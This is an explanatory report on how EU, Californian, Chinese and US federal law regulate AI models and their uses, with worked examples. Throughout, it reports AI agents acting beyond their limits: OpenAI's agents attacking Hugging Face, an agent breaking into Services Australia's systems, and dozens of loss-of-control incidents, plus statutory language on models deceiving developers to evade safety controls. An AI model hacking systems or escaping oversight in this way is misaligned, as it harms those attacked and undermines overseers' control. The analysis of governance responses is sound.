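Every developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation for regulators and tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. The developer must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video.

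Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also add a model below the threshold after considering its test results, its abilities and how widely people use it. The Act presumes a model has wide reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

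The Act therefore already uses compute as a first filter, much as Heim and Koessler recommend, and allows the number of users to be considered too. But the duties it imposes mainly concern safety. The developer must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. It does not have to keep an old version running or arrange a backup, even if 10,000 businesses depend on the model.

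A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, supplies the detail. Developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply, while others have to show this in their own way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The safety chapter covers four main risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach and ten for a death.

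The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for developers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

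Companies that build on a model also have their own channel for complaining to the AI Office if the developer withholds documentation they need. Fair-access proposals include a similar channel, but the AI Office's does not give a company like Windsurf any right to the model itself.

The Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. On 24 August the Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were more complex than their title suggested. The Office does not appear to have fined anyone yet.

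It is already under pressure to do more. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post. By October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had presented such incidents as the first test of the new powers.

National authorities, which will enforce most of the high-risk rules, are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. This is a practical weakness of use-level rules, because authorities in every country have to supervise thousands of companies.

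### When a customer takes on the supplier's duties

A company can take on a provider's duties under the AI Act without changing any code. Suppose a software firm uses its coding agent to rank applicants for programming jobs. From December 2027 the firm will be the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the agent a high-risk purpose. A company will also become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

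The coding agent's original supplier will no longer be responsible for the system in its new use. It must still cooperate and provide the information the firm needs, unless the supplier has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Suppliers therefore have a reason to rule out those uses in their terms, even if they expect customers to ignore the restriction. A customer who ignored it would have all of the duties but less of the information needed to fulfil them.

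Changing the model itself follows a different rule. The Commission's guidelines treat a customer as a new model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. Imagine that the developer trained a trillion-parameter model on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

The symptom-advice company would become a model provider if it used 4 × 10²⁵ operations to fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens of helpline records takes 6 × 10²⁰ operations, about one 67,000th of that amount, so the company would remain a customer. Nearly every other business that fine-tunes a model will also remain a customer.

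This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but even a little fine-tuning can make a model dangerous. The rule for high-risk systems depends on purpose, so it should eventually cover the symptom service, but it will not cover someone who removes a model's safety training and publishes the result for no particular purpose.

The EU has lighter rules for open-weight models if their licence lets anyone use, modify and share them and the developer publishes enough about how they work. The developer still needs a copyright policy and a summary of training data, but does not have to prepare documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. A symptom service that uses a small open-weight model may therefore have to find the model's weaknesses itself.

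That leniency ends if the model has systemic risk. The developer then has the same duties as the developer of a closed model, and the Commission can order it to withdraw the model, but not the copies people have already downloaded.

### The veto of SB 1047

SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on frontier models, would have gone further than the EU's law in one important respect. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million. It would have required developers to hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties or similar harm.

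Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions", whether or not anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or for an important decision. He also argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give people a "false sense of security".

These objections point to different remedies. A legislature should regulate uses if the setting matters most, but require models of every size to be tested for dangerous abilities if small models can be as dangerous as large ones. Newsom also wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the next bill, he then convened a working group of experts, which reported in June 2025.

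Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also ignores the deployment context, so his argument about context did not change what triggers California's law. The argument may have helped reduce what the law requires, since SB 53 mostly obliges developers to publish and follow their safety plans.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model does not count unless its own training also passes the threshold. The law does not exempt open-weight models. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

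A large developer must publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. Every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such risks from using its models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the reports many already publish, known as system cards, can satisfy this duty.

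Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Each violation can cost a large developer up to $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just counts as large.

Late amendments weakened the bill. According to the California State Assembly, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, kept the assessments of internal use out of public view, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had caused harm.

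The last of these changes mattered within a year, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was injured, so the attack did not meet SB 53's definition of a reportable loss of control. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, considers this a mistake. SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the attack, since its definition of an incident included a model acting without a user's request in a way that raised the risk of serious harm.

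One part of SB 53 might still apply. The National Law Review summary lists a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls as a reportable incident. But the statute excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it and requires evidence that the deception materially increased the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could dispute that such evidence exists.

### Enforcement in California

SB 53 also makes a developer's promises enforceable. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI may have broken the law by releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, the law gives the public a way to hold companies to their promises, though it also gives cautious companies a reason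 to promise less.

Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI asked the state in August to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards". Without waiting for an amendment, the California Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws apply to a company's conduct, so the state does not have to show how much compute OpenAI used or that anyone was hurt.

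The complaint alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also accuses the company of misleading the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of its more than 80 loss-of-control incidents.

The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be only $400,000. The court could also count violations differently, such as by the number of people misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the penalty.

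The suit also shows how much a disclosure law depends on the company's cooperation. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the attorney general accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and blog posts. If a subpoena produces so little, a regulator that relies on quarterly summaries is unlikely to learn much more. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

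New York and Illinois have taken the same approach, with some stricter terms. Both give developers 72 hours to report an incident and allow penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois also requires independent audits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states have enacted their laws. A large developer will have to satisfy all of them, so it will probably follow the strictest deadline everywhere.

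### China's rules on services

China's Interim Measures for generative AI apply to companies that offer a service to the public in mainland China, but not to those that only do research or use a model internally. The provider is responsible for the content its system generates, which must uphold "core socialist values". If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must also get a security assessment and register its algorithm.

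This is a use-level trigger in a broad sense, since the rules apply to public services whatever their purpose. A homework helper and a symptom-advice service both have to deal with the internet regulator. The regulator also examines the underlying model. A company that builds its product on an already registered model can follow a simpler procedure, but must display the model's name and registration number.

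Approval in China can therefore pass from a model to the products built on it, which does not happen in the EU or California. This saves small companies from repeating the developer's tests and lets users know which model they are using. But a model's approval is weak evidence that a particular service gives safe medical advice. The system exists partly to control political speech, which other countries would not want to copy.

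The Measures cover services offered to the Chinese public, so they do not apply when someone in Ohio, for example, downloads an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and runs it locally. The regulator has drawn up separate rules for companion-style services. A December 2025 draft would have required these services to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

### Washington and the states

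Congress has not passed a general law on AI models, but it has repeatedly discussed stopping the states from passing their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court, though such an order cannot repeal them. In June 2026 the White House set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share some models with the government before release.

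The most detailed federal proposal is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft by a Republican and a Democrat in the House (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). It borrows SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its $500 million line for large developers. It also exempts companies with revenue of $50 million or less. This exemption would leave out a well-funded laboratory that had trained an enormous model but not yet sold anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would cover such a laboratory.

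In other ways the draft is stronger than SB 53. Large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody, so OpenAI would have had 15 days to report the attack on Hugging Face. Releasing a model's weights could also require a new public report.

In exchange, the states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. They could still apply general laws and regulate what happens once a company deploys a model. The draft thus divides power between governments by distinguishing models from their uses.

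The bipartisan draft bill in Congress would probably preempt SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) adds to these AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data, and part of another California law on labelling generated content. California's suit against OpenAI concerns testing during development, but it could probably continue because it relies on general laws on unfair competition and nuisance.

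It would often be hard to tell whether a law regulates a model's development or its deployment. Suppose a state required companion apps to respond safely to users who mention suicide. A company could comply by adding a filter, which is part of deployment, or by retraining its model, which is part of development. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this kind of uncertainty for any chatbot law that affects how developers train or test a model before release.

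The draft also leaves a gap between federal and state power. It would stop states from regulating the development of any model, but would impose its own duties only on developers of the very largest. Neither the states nor this federal law would set rules for developing a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, for example. Small, specialised models would also fall into this gap, which gives some force to Newsom's warning about them.

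In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thinks its effect on state laws would make it harmful overall unless Congress changes it. The Future of Privacy Forum stresses that the draft would override far less state law than the failed 2025 moratorium. Both are right, but a legislator deciding how to vote has to compare the draft with the laws it would displace rather than with the moratorium.

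In September, senators were working on a different bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Existing American frontier laws don't give any regulator the power to block a model's release. If Congress had enacted the bill before June, the government might have had a published standard to apply when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

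### Three products under two legal systems

Suppose that the developer of the model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations has annual revenue above $500 million, and that the three imaginary companies sell their products in both California and the EU. The main duties specific to AI would be:

| Who owes the duty | To whom | In the EU | In California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The three companies | Information about the model's abilities and limits | Nothing directly, though they can read what it publishes |
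| Developer | Regulators | Technical documentation and reports of serious incidents | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use |
| Developer | The public | Summary of training data | Safety framework, model reports and summary of training data |
| Symptom-advice company | Users and regulators | Disclosure that it is an AI; probably the full high-risk duties from August 2028 | No suggestion that the AI is a licensed clinician; summary of the data used for fine-tuning |
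| Coding-agent company | Customers | Very little | Very little |
| Companion-app company | Users | Disclosure that it is an AI; no harmful exploitation of children | The same disclosure, a plan for users at risk of suicide, and reminders for children |

The two systems differ most in how they treat the developer's relationship with its customers. In the EU, the symptom-advice company can demand information about the model and complain if the developer does not provide it. SB 53 gives the company no such right and, as the compliance firm Secure Privacy points out, imposes no direct duties on companies that only buy or use such models. These companies can still use the published reports to compare suppliers.

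California can also treat the same fine-tuning more strictly than the EU does. The 100 million tokens of helpline records are far too few to make the symptom-advice company a model provider in the EU. But under California's AB 2013, anyone who materially changes a public generative AI system by fine-tuning it is a developer, so the company would have to publish a summary of those records. Neither approach is obviously better, since the EU law deals with who is responsible for a model's dangers and AB 2013 deals with where its data came from.

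In the EU, the symptom service probably counts as a medical device if it helps people decide whether they are seriously ill. If so, it needs certification under medical-device law now rather than in 2028. The AI Act would add duties on data, oversight and records. A general chatbot that answers the same questions may avoid these requirements if its developer does not offer it for medical purposes.

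The companion app has fewer duties in the EU than one might expect. The EU does not list emotional companionship as a high-risk purpose, and its ban on exploiting children applies only where a system distorts their behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. California's SB 243 is more specific and lets injured users sue. Since January 2026, it has required companion services to have a plan for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, services must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine and should take a break.

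The lightest duties apply to the coding agent, although it can do the most without a person's approval. Writing software is not a high-risk purpose in the EU, and California has no statute on what such an agent may delete. If the agent destroys a customer's records, the customer must rely mainly on its contract and ordinary liability law. California's AB 316 at least stops the company from blaming the AI's autonomy.

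Europe's new product liability rules would not help this customer much. They treat software as a product and apply to products sold after 9 December 2026. But they cover the loss of data only if nobody used the data for professional purposes, so a business could not claim for lost accounts.

### Infrastructure and agent duties in these laws

Some of the duties that infrastructure scholars want already exist in a limited form. The EU requires developers to inform the companies that depend on them and to protect the most capable models from theft. SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* lists this among the law's main provisions. CalCompute would be a small public option for computing power, but not for a finished model.

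None of these laws includes a duty to serve or a general ban on discriminating between customers. If Anthropic cut off Windsurf again, European law would still entitle Windsurf to documentation about the model, even though Windsurf could no longer use it. Developers in the EU must keep that documentation up to date, but they do not have to warn customers before they replace a model. A developer could therefore still move a hundred symptom services to a new version on the same morning.

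Ideas about agents have influenced the American laws more visibly. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It also covers a model that evades the control of its developer or user (Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025)). This is close to what O'Keefe and colleagues propose, because it applies a standard written for people to the system's conduct, but all the duties still fall on the developer.

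However, the harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Ordinary failures by agents cause much less harm. None of the laws described here requires an agent to have an ID, and only the EU's postponed high-risk rules would require a way for people to stop a system.

None of these laws would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia that an agent had broken into its computers in the Medicare breach. Nobody was hurt, so SB 53 would probably not have required a report. The AI Act mostly leaves out models that a developer uses only for its own research, and its definition of a serious incident also requires serious harm. China's Measures apply to services offered to the public. Under the Great American AI Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control, but only confidentially, to a federal agency that could share the report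 with state attorneys general.
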